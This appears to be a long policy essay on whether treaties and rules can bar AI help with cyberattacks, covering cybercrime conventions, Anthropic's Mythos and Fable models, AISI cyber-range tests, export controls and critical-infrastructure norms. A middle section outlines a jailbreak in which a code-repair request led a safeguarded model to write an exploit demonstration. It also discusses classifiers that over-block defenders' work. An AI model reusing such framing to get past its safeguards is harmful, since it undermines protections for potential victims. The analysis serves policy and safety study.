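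The spyware sale is a difficult case for the conventions. If the firm's customers are police with a court order, they may be acting with right, and the sender may have committed no crime. If they are the secret police of one country hacking an exile in another, the exile's new country will probably deny that they had the right, and neither article settles whose authority counts.

Members also have considerable freedom in how they apply the rules. The Budapest drafters left the exact meaning of "intentionally" to each country. A state that joins the UN convention may decline to apply Article 11 to hacking programs, as long as it punishes people who sell or distribute passwords and similar data. Azerbaijan, one of the first members, has declared that it will impose criminal liability for other breaches of the article only where they cause serious harm, and will treat minor ones as lesser violations.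 The United States used a similar option when it ratified the Budapest Convention in 2006 to exclude tools built primarily to damage data or disrupt systems.

### Signatures and ratifications

The Budapest Convention is in force and had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Kazakhstan handed over its ratification in October, the Kazakh outlet Lifenews reports. The United States is a party, but Russia and China are not.

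The UN convention is not yet in force because it needs 40 ratifications. In early November it had three, along with 95 signatures, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam as having ratified it. Russia, China, Iran, North Korea, Britain, France and the EU were among the first to sign, in October 2025. Germany, Canada and India have since signed. The United States did not sign at the ceremony in Hanoi and told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it was still reviewing the treaty. The Dutch government had not recorded it as a signatory by late September 2026.

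More states are preparing to ratify the convention. Kazakhstan's parliament has approved ratification, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to join international cooperation in combating cybercrime*. The Russian parliament is due to receive the treaty by the end of 2026, though Meduza expects Russia to attach reservations. States can sign until 31 December 2026, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), and the convention will take effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

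A signature alone doesn't oblige a government to change its laws, and North Korea signed while facing accusations of large-scale theft by hacking. Still, the United States is bound by one of these treaties, and China and Russia have signed the other. The major powers can evidently agree, at least on paper, that private people should not break into computers or knowingly supply criminals with the means to do so. That is more agreement than the UN talks on cyber weapons have produced, and a ban on AI help could build on it.

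### Defining an AI model as a hacking tool

To control AI by the Wassenaar method, a drafter would have to describe the model. The list already covers software specially designed or modified to generate intrusion software, and a model that writes exploits does generate it. But the same model also writes tax software and speeches. Its developer didn't design it specially for hacking, so the entry probably wouldn't cover it.

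A small security company might train an open model further to find flaws in its clients' networks and write exploits to prove the flaws are real. Because the company has specially modified the model, it might need an export licence. The rule could then cover a defender's specialised product but not a general model that is better at hacking.

The drafter could remove the words "specially designed" and cover every model able to write a working exploit. The rule would then apply to most of the strongest coding models, including when people use them for ordinary work. Adding a minimum score on a hacking test would narrow the rule again, but the drafter would then be limiting capability instead of defining a hacking tool.

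The exemption for published information would also be a problem. If it applied to models, a company that kept control of its model and sold access to it would need a licence, while one that posted the weights for anyone to download would not.

Mulbry's preference for specific lists suggests improving the tool method by defining forbidden outputs instead of forbidden models. A complete ransomware program, with the ransom note and the code that locks every file, is fairly easy to recognise. Banning models from writing one would hinder defenders somewhat, since some testers imitate ransomware to see how their clients cope, but much less than a ban on exploits would. However, a criminal can ask for the pieces separately. Code that encrypts files is also part of ordinary backup software, and a request for that code alone includes no ransom note to distinguish it.

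### What the developer knew

A rule based on intent doesn't have to describe the model. Suppose a programmer trains a model on malicious code and advertises it to criminals as free of restrictions. He has adapted a program primarily for crime and wants criminals to use it, so a law based on Article 11 would cover him without mentioning AI. The drafters of both conventions avoided naming particular technologies for this reason. Anjum and Abdalla argue that states should show what existing law fails to cover before adding AI offences to the UN convention, and Britain has asked for a similar test.

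The user can also be guilty. Article 11 covers obtaining a hacking program, so a thief who asks a model for one in order to rob a bank may commit an offence when he receives the code, before he attacks the bank.

The law is much harder to apply to a mainstream developer, which sells a general model to millions of people and knows that some of them are criminals, but not which ones. Suppose 100,000 users ask for help with exploits in a month and 500 of them mean to commit a crime. The developer can be practically certain that its model will assist crimes, but the chance that any one of these users means to commit one is only 1 in 200. British law makes it an offence to supply a hacking tool "believing that it is likely to be used" for a computer crime. A court looking at one conversation would presumably find no such belief, but a prosecutor might use the month's figures to argue that the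 developer held it.

The Budapest Convention also has provisions on corporate liability and on aiding and abetting. They don't resolve the problem, because countries may interpret intention differently. Some courts treat a person who foresees a crime and accepts it as having intended it, while others require that the person wanted the crime or was nearly certain it would happen. The same AI answer could therefore make its developer guilty in one country but not in another.

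China has proposed a stricter standard for a supplementary protocol to the UN convention. Anjum and Abdalla report that it could make providers of advertising, technical support and payment services liable if they "knew or should have known" that criminals were using them. If the standard were extended to AI, a developer could not escape liability by never checking for criminal use. But a court would have to decide, case by case, which warning signs a careful developer would have noticed. To avoid liability, a company might read its customers' conversations or refuse most questions about security. The EU opposes putting treaty obligations directly on private bodies, and Anjum and Abdalla worry that vague duties would make companies do the work of the police.

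### A court and a model have different evidence

The intent rule works reasonably well in court because investigators can collect evidence after the act. They can read the suspect's messages, follow his payments and see which computers he entered. The defence can produce a contract to show that he was testing a client's network, and the judge may take months to decide.

A model has to answer within seconds, often based only on the request. If the user writes that he wants to lock a hospital's records for ransom, the model can refuse. Most users who want an exploit give no reason, because security engineers use a model as they would a search engine, without explaining themselves. Others lie, as the China-linked hackers who used Claude in 2025 did. Even an honest user's purpose may change. An employee who asks for an exploit to test his company's network can lose his job a week later and use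 the exploit for revenge.

Developers can also check the customer's earlier requests, the payment details and whether many accounts are working on the same target. This lets them stop some criminals, but it only shows how likely a customer is to be one, so developers still have no bright line and must weigh the risk of helping a thief against the risk of turning away an engineer.

A firmer rule may be possible for AI agents that attack live systems. An agent could refuse to start until the user proved control of the target, for instance by placing a code on the server, as website owners already do to prove ownership to search engines. The developer would be checking for the owner's consent, which determines whether an attack is "without right", and would not need to guess the user's motives. Users could cheat by disguising a victim's system as their own, but a regulator could at least check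 whether the developer had required proof. The rule would not help when a model only writes code that the user runs elsewhere.

### Why refusing biological requests may cost less

Requests about biological weapons raise the same question of intent as requests about cyberattacks. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may use identical words to ask how a dangerous virus spreads. The Stimson Center says that laboratory work on a biological weapon can also be practically identical to research on protection against it.

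The stronger reason for treating the two fields differently is how much refusals would hinder people with honest purposes. Very few people need instructions for making a virus deadlier or turning it into a spray. Most of them work in institutions that control such research, and a developer could arrange separate access for them. Refusing everybody else would slow little useful work, while one wrong answer could contribute to an epidemic. A developer can therefore refuse without deciding whether the user is lying.

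A similar refusal for exploits would affect far more people. Nearly every organisation runs software that somebody has to test, and Lin points out that a defender who refrains from developing a cyber weapon has no assurance that others will do the same. Refusing all 100,000 people in the earlier example would turn away 99,500 who had an honest reason to ask. Some would lose a few minutes, but others would leave a flaw unfixed because they could not prove to a manager that it mattered.

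This is a difference of degree, and it holds only for part of biology. Many students and laboratory workers ask ordinary questions about growing bacteria or ordering DNA, and a model that refused all such questions would do a lot of harm. There may also be a few cyber requests that few people have a legitimate reason to make. Hardly anyone needs code that disables the safety controls of a particular chemical plant, apart from the controls' manufacturer and its customers. A supporter of a cyber red line could start with requests like that, although the line would not cover most hacking.

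### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France are now trying to distinguish legitimate users of hacking tools from abusive ones, instead of classifying the tools themselves. In February 2024 they launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks among governments, companies and campaigners about the commercial trade in spyware, exploits and hacking for hire. In April 2025 more than twenty states supported a voluntary code of practice for governments. The participants accept that police and intelligence services may buy these tools lawfully, but want governments to supervise their own use, choose suppliers carefully and discourage sales to customers who would abuse the tools.

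Governments already sort buyers and sellers in other ways. In 2021 the United States blacklisted NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, as the Stimson Center notes. A blacklist is about as clear as a rule can be, because an exporter only has to check for a name, but it misses firms that officials haven't discovered, and an owner can open a new company under a new name. The Stimson Center also sees a model in the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which governs sales of conventional weapons. Exporting states must refuse a sale in the worst cases, such as weapons for genocide, and assess the risk of abuse in the rest. Licensing officers can spend weeks on that assessment and ask their intelligence services about the buyer.

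AI developers could also restrict a model's strongest hacking functions to customers they have vetted. They would then not have to define a hacking tool or guess intent in each conversation, but somebody would have to decide which customers are responsible. Presumably Britain and France would include their own intelligence services and Russia would object. A developer that relied on official documents might also find it easier to approve a spyware firm with a government contract than a freelance tester who looks for flaws in her spare time.

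## Claude Mythos Preview: one skill for attack and defence

In April 2026 Anthropic put the idea of vetted customers into practice when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to sell to the public because it was so good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave access to selected companies and open-source developers (programmers who publish their code for anyone to use and inspect) so that they could repair important software before similar models became common.

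The case tests the claim that attack and defence need nearly the same skills. If the skills differ at some stage, a ban could apply from that stage onwards.

### From finding a flaw to using it

An engineer who maintains hospital record software and a thief who wants to lock those records for ransom both start by looking for a flaw in the software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff used the model to look for flaws. They placed a program in an isolated test environment and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph, asking it to find a security flaw. The model ranked the program's files by how likely each was to contain one. Copies of the model then read the most promising files and ran the program to test for suspected flaws. A thief who had the hospital software could give the model the same prompt.

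Next, the engineer and the thief both have to prove that the flaw is real. The engineer doesn't want to waste a week on a false alarm, and a failed attack may alert the hospital to the thief. Mythos Preview's reports therefore included a short exploit as proof and instructions for reproducing the result.

The third step is to judge how serious the flaw is. The engineer needs to know this to decide which flaws to fix first, and the thief to pick one that will get him to the records. The model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. The surest way to find out how serious a flaw is is to try to build the full exploit. A defender can often stop earlier, because she can fix a flaw knowing only that it crashes the program, while the thief needs control of the machine.

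After that, their work differs. The engineer writes a fix, checks that it breaks nothing else and persuades hospitals to install it. The thief has to get into a particular hospital's network, reach the right computers, avoid the security staff and lock the records.

Once published, the engineer's fix can still help the thief, because it shows where the flaw was and hospitals that haven't installed it remain exposed. According to Carlini and colleagues, turning such a fix into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, and Mythos Preview can do it faster and without human help.

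### A model that could find flaws but not exploit them

For a short time, Anthropic's best model was much better at finding flaws for defenders to fix than at writing the exploits attackers use. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's last public model before Mythos Preview, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software. But it almost never wrote a working exploit on its own. Anthropic gave it flaws it had already found in the Firefox web browser, and it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

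This is good evidence for people who think a line is possible. A rule could allow models like Opus 4.6 and forbid models like Mythos Preview, and defenders would keep a tool that finds hundreds of flaws.

Future models would be hard to keep on the permitted side of such a line. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. Its ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made it better at fixing flaws. A developer trying to build a better repair tool may therefore get a better exploit writer as well. This is one company's experience with one series of models. A developer that deliberately held back exploit writing might have more success, but it would still have to show that the model's repair work hadn't suffered.

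*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks, more than its ability to find flaws. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for an exploit that would let them run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete one by morning. This suggests a large uplift for novices, though it is an anecdote and not an uplift study.

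### What the defenders gained

By 22 May, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The results show how much human work remains after a model reports a flaw.

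| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | High or critical flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Finders usually allow 90 days for a fix, and most of the reports were newer than that, so the last figure was bound to rise. But some volunteers who maintain these projects had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

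An outside check about five months into the programme was less favourable. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of flaws. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger and 202 were marked as fixed, although Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes. Among flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that highly. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, but anyone can check his figures against the ledger.

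In April, contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. They may have judged each flaw by what it could do in principle, whereas maintainers know whether an attacker could actually reach it. Garrity gives the example of curl, a file-transfer program whose maintainer confirmed one of the five flaws that Mythos Preview reported.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing details. If he is right, attackers who can't use the model lose little ability to find flaws. His objection doesn't apply to the Firefox result, which concerned exploits for flaws that a weaker model had already found.

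Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the new models to fuzzers, programs that feed random data into software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now routinely use them to secure open-source code. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could gain more in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly.

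The slow repairs are a reason to take the short-term worry seriously. A thief needs only one flaw that a hospital hasn't fixed, while the hospital depends on somebody to check each flaw, fix it and distribute the fix. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to fix on average. Defenders move faster when they own the code. In three weeks, companies used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Anthropic doesn't say how serious these were, but fixing that many suggests that defenders can do a great deal without the model that is best at writing exploits.

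### The UK institute's simulated attack

The best outside evidence on Mythos Preview as an attacker comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a practice network that imitates a company's and that evaluators can attack without harming anyone. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling every machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

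Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers there, so we can infer little from the failure about its skill with the equipment.

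In May, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the rise from three to six on the first range. The result on the second range is firmer evidence of progress because no model had finished that range before.

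In both ranges, the evaluators gave the model access to the network at the start, so it didn't have to break in from outside. The networks were small, and nobody was defending them. The model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real intruder might have a stolen password cancelled within minutes. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access, but that the test can't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The finding is still serious because many clinics and town councils have small, weakly defended systems.

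A regulator could use a range like this to apply the example about "hardened" infrastructure in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, but would first need to add active defences. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and staff who respond to incidents, which would also test how well a model can avoid detection.

### Stages that few defenders need

Attackers need some skills much more than defenders do. These include hiding, persistence (keeping access to a system after its owner restarts the machines or changes the passwords), and running an operation against a live victim while adjusting the plan as the victim reacts. An engineer fixing hospital software in a laboratory doesn't need any of these skills.

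A ban could therefore allow the early steps and cover only the later ones. It might forbid developers from offering a model that keeps hidden access to a system, or evades the system's defenders, without the owner's consent. The engineer could still ask the model to find the flaw, prove it and fix it.

Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into the companies' own systems, reasonably object that a flat ban on AI help with the later stages of an attack would keep them from using tools that criminals were using. Some of their tests check whether security staff will notice an intruder, and a bank would get false confidence from such a test if the tester made no effort to hide. Since January 2025, EU law has required important financial firms to undergo realistic tests on live systems at least every three years.

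An exemption for authorised testing would answer much of this. Far fewer people do this testing than write or repair software, and testers normally have a signed contract that names the systems they may attack. An AI developer could ask for the contract, or for proof that the client controls the target. Testers would face a burden similar to that on vaccine researchers who need special access to information on dangerous viruses.

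The exemption works less well when a model only writes code, because the pieces can look innocent. Code that relaunches a program after a restart could be part of malware or ordinary backup software. If a model had helped the Volt Typhoon hackers with one command at a time, the requests might have looked like routine maintenance.

A late-stage ban would also not cover the skill that worried Anthropic most. An experienced gang that received a complete exploit could hide its activity and extort victims without AI help, as such gangs did before AI. The ban would hinder novices more, since they might get an exploit overnight but not know what to do once inside a system. It would also cover fully autonomous attacks, in which the model has to carry out every stage.

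So attack and defence skills differ mostly at the end of the work. A ban covering only that stage would be fairly clear and would hinder defenders little. Extending it to the earlier stage of exploit writing would stop more attacks but also affect engineers who need proof that a flaw is serious.

### Safeguards that stop defenders too

Anthropic had to choose such a line when it released the next version of the model in June. It sold the public version as Claude Fable 5. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

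Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how they sort security requests. A request to build a chain of exploits counts as harmful, while a request to find flaws in a program counts as ambiguous because the person may be a defender. The classifiers block both kinds, along with some requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance that a harmful one gets through.

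This rule was made for speed and caution, but it also hindered defenders. Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise says that broad restrictions on dual-use cyber help can slow defensive work. The safeguards hindered defenders less than plain refusals would have, because Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that could still answer many of them. Anthropic also runs a verification programme that lifts some safeguards for security professionals, including penetration testers.

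Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model does what its safeguards should prevent. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. A defender would make the same request. To fix the flaws, the model had to identify them, and in one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit one.

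Anthropic considered the result harmless. It found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. This account comes from Anthropic itself, which had a great deal of money at stake in the dispute. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

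Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. To close this kind of gap completely, a developer would have to stop its model from repairing insecure code, which is one of the most useful things the model can do for a defender.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since begun drafting a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The draft would score each one on four scales:

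- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could discover it

Such scores could help companies decide what to fix first, but they would make a poor bright line, because two experts could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a jailbreak deserved a high or a middling score.

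### The US order of June 2026

The Amazon report led to the order that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the strongest government intervention against an AI model up to that point. The government issued the order on 12 June, three days after the models' release. Anthropic switched off both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

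According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the government's security concern. The company complied but objected that applying the same standard to its competitors would "essentially halt all new model deployments". In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check nationality.

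On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at around 100 American organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Csernatoni and Pawlak were out of date when they described the order as still in force in July.

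In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on the release of future models and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter, quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the department reserved the right to bring back the licensing requirement.

The order was a bright line of a sort, because a person either is a foreign national or isn't, but it had little to do with who was likely to attack anyone. It would have allowed access to an American criminal while barring a nurse in Toronto who used Fable 5 to draft a letter. It also interrupted defensive work, because Anthropic had to cut off the American partners who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws.

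### Who counts as a trusted defender

Under restricted access, the developer checks a customer once, and the customer can then use the model's full abilities. OpenAI took the same approach with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and in June it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the US government had approved.

Choosing the customers is the hard part. Anthropic started with companies that make widely used software, which makes sense because a fix in Google's or Microsoft's code protects millions of users. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Most countries still have no members. When the US government partly reopened access in June, foreign partners waited longer than American ones, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore their access.

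The AZB reports that observers criticised the restrictions on GPT-5.6 and asked how the authorities decide who qualifies as trusted. A national regulator could publish criteria and let rejected applicants appeal, but different countries would find it much harder to agree on criteria. The company that runs most of China's power grid protects the electricity of more than a billion people, so it should rank near the top by any measure of need. Washington would be very unlikely to approve it, because a model that finds flaws in Chinese substations could also find flaws in American ones, and the company answers to the government that the United States blames for Volt Typhoon. Beijing has the same reason to distrust an American utility that uses such a model with US government approval.

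A treaty that allowed only trusted defenders to use the strongest models would need a way to identify them. A cutoff date, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty uses to define nuclear-weapon states, would not work for hospitals and power companies, because their number changes every year and their staff leave for other jobs.

Governments might find it easier to share the model's results than the model itself. When Anthropic reports a flaw in an open-source program and a volunteer fixes it, users in Shanghai can install the fix as soon as users in Chicago. Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them, which would help. But a foreign company needs a model of its own to find flaws in software that it wrote for itself and doesn't want to show to outsiders, because sharing results doesn't help there.

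### Models that anyone can download

Restricting access also works only if attackers don't have an equally capable model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and a vetting programme can't screen people who do this.

The June dispute produced some evidence of how capable these models had become. Anthropic's tests included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models people can download. It found the same flaws that the Amazon researchers had found with Fable 5 and could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. A thief therefore no longer needed a restricted model for the easier part of the work. But the flaws were fairly simple, and much weaker Claude models managed the demonstration too, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K2.7 could match Mythos Preview on a hard target.

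It is uncertain how long the harder part will stay out of reach. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average in general ability. The lag could be longer in hacking, where the leading model had just improved abruptly. The lag between closed models was very short. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished AISI's first range in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's result from April.

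The pace of improvement also makes any lag between closed and open-weight models hard to rely on. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than that trend predicted. If open-weight developers stay a constant distance behind, their models will still reach the level closed models had in April 2026, which was already enough to take over a small undefended network.

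Restricted access therefore gives defenders some extra time, probably months. In May, Anthropic expected many companies to soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and it presented Glasswing as a head start for defenders. The value of that head start depends on how quickly people repair the flaws the model finds. By Garrity's count, the public ledger recorded 202 repairs in the first five months.

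## Drawing the line around critical infrastructure

Limits on skills or customers hinder defenders, so many people who want a narrower ban would put certain targets off limits instead of restricting the tools. A developer could then help anyone look for flaws but not help anyone attack a power grid. President Biden tried a version of this in June 2021, a month after a ransomware attack led an American company to shut down a major fuel pipeline. At a meeting in Geneva, he gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that he said should be off limits.

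The list of off-limits targets that Biden gave Putin in 2021 was the American government's own list of critical infrastructure, which covers power and water but also shopping centres and theme parks. Critics complained that Biden had implicitly permitted attacks on everything else. Any list of protected targets is open to this complaint, and adding targets to answer it brings the rule closer to a ban on all hacking.

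### The UN norm of 2015

Russia had already accepted a similar rule, at least on paper. Russian and American experts both approved the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which includes critical infrastructure in one of its eleven voluntary norms. Under that norm, reproduced in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021), a state "should not conduct or knowingly support" information and communications technology activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law" and also either "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or "otherwise impairs the use and operation of critical infrastructure" in providing "services to the public".

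The first condition greatly narrows the norm, because an attack that international law allows does not breach the norm, whatever the damage. The law allows some attacks on infrastructure in war, and governments disagree about what it prohibits in peacetime. France holds that another state's cyber intrusion can violate its sovereignty, while Britain has said since 2018 that international law contains no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. They could therefore agree on the facts of a hack of a waterworks and still disagree about whether the norm applied.

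UN members confirmed the narrow reading in 2021, when they agreed in a working group report that norms "do not seek to limit or prohibit" action that international law permits. The report is in the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN database.

The norm can still be useful because a victim can cite it without persuading the attacker to accept a new principle. The United States had pressed for it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. But in a briefing for governments published by ICANN GAC (2019), the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and experts, used it as an example of how norms can be "fairly abstract". An AI developer would need to know which facilities the norm covers, and the UN text lets each state decide that.

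### Three governments' lists

*Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a paper from the Berlin think tank Interface, points out that states claim the right to decide for themselves what counts as critical infrastructure, and that some don't publish their lists. The published American, European and Chinese rules differ in which infrastructure they cover and in their method for identifying it.

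The United States lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The list dates from 2013, and the Biden administration kept it in 2024. A 2022 EU directive on the resilience of critical entities names 11 sectors, and member states then choose individual organisations within them. A separate EU directive on cybersecurity covers more sectors. China's 2021 regulations name eight fields, including energy, finance and the defence industry, and add any other important network whose failure or loss of data could seriously endanger the country or the public. Chinese regulators decide which systems qualify and notify the operators.

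| Facility | United States | EU resilience directive | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large sports stadium | Covered, as a commercial facility | Not covered | Not named |
| Artillery-shell factory | Covered, as defence industry | Not covered | Covered if regulators designate it |
| Hospital | Covered | Covered if the member state designates it | Not named, but may count as a public service |

Hackers disrupted the wireless network and ticketing at the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The same attack on a stadium in Los Angeles would hit critical infrastructure under the US definition, but in Paris it would fall outside both EU lists and count only if France had protected the stadium under its own rules.

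The law can leave out parts of a sector that everyone considers critical. Germany's cybersecurity rules for critical infrastructure have long applied only to hospitals with at least 30,000 inpatient cases a year. Interface notes that a state following the UN norm and German law to the letter might conclude that it was allowed to disrupt a smaller hospital, even though patients there could also die.

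Negotiators could avoid this by writing their own list into the treaty. All three governments' lists already include energy, transport, finance and some part of the water system, so negotiators could start there. They would still have to settle the harder question of what the protection means when an army uses the same systems.

### Infrastructure that serves armies too

About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Western governments blamed Russia for the attack. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, but so did households across Europe and a German manufacturer, which lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines.

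The laws of war allow an army to attack something civilians use if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and disabling it brings a definite military advantage. The attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against that advantage. A lawyer could therefore argue that part of the Viasat attack was lawful, and the argument would depend on the kind of weighing that a bright line is supposed to avoid.

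A flat ban would protect a whole network even if the military used it. Armies would then have good reason to route their messages through civilian systems, and their enemies would have good reason to break the ban. Exempting infrastructure with military users would leave a national power grid unprotected, because it supplies barracks as well as homes. The American and Chinese lists of critical infrastructure add to the problem by including arms factories, which are ordinary military targets in a war.

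The wind turbines also show how damage can cross borders. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, UN members acknowledged in the same 2021 report that private firms may own critical infrastructure and that several states may share it. A commander who thinks he is disabling one country's network may also disable a neutral country's.

### Access without damage

The UN norm covers activity that damages or impairs infrastructure, so it does not clearly cover an intruder who gains access and waits. A stricter ban could also cover this pre-positioning, but Interface warns that it is often impossible to tell whether an intruder intends disruption or only espionage, and that the intention can change quickly during an operation.

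The paper suggests two kinds of evidence that an intruder intends to disrupt a system. One is the target, since a foreign intruder at a water utility is probably preparing for more than spying. The other is the tool, if it is malicious software written for industrial equipment or built so that its users can easily add a function that wipes data. Checking for such tools would have missed much of Volt Typhoon's activity, because its hackers relied on the administrators' own tools.

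A ban would not need evidence of purpose if it forbade any unauthorised access to a listed system. This would be a much brighter line, but governments would accept it only for systems they had little to gain from spying on. Telephone companies carry diplomatic secrets, which makes them targets for the major powers. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several US telephone companies. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that British intelligence had hacked Belgium's main operator, Belgacom.

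Governments might also want to keep access for deterrence. Interface lists malware in the Russian power grid as an example of pre-positioning. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed such malware there, partly as a warning. A no-access rule would require the United States to remove any such malware and trust Russia and China to do the same.

### What a model can know about the target

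In November 2023, hackers whom US agencies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over a controller that helped regulate water pressure at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. They also hit a controller at a brewery in nearby Pittsburgh. Both devices were made by the Israeli company Unitronics. If someone had asked an AI model how to get into that type of controller, the request would not have indicated whether the target was a water system or a brewery.

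It is even harder to tell whether an exploit for an operating system will be used against critical infrastructure. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, spread through a flaw in Windows and locked computers at hospitals across England. A programmer asking for help exploiting that flaw would have had no reason to mention hospitals. A rule against helping with attacks on hospitals would therefore not have applied to the request unless the rule covered every exploit for Windows.

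Attackers sometimes hit the wrong target. In 2020 a ransomware gang locked computers at Düsseldorf's university hospital and left a note addressed to the university. When police told the gang it had hit a hospital, it handed over the decryption key. An AI model relying only on the gang's description of its target would have had worse information than the gang.

Some requests do reveal what kind of facility is involved. Industroyer, the malware that attackers used to cut power in part of Kyiv in 2016, sent commands in the specialised communication protocols that electrical substations use. An AI model could recognise that such code is meant for the grid, but an engineer testing her own substation might need the same commands.

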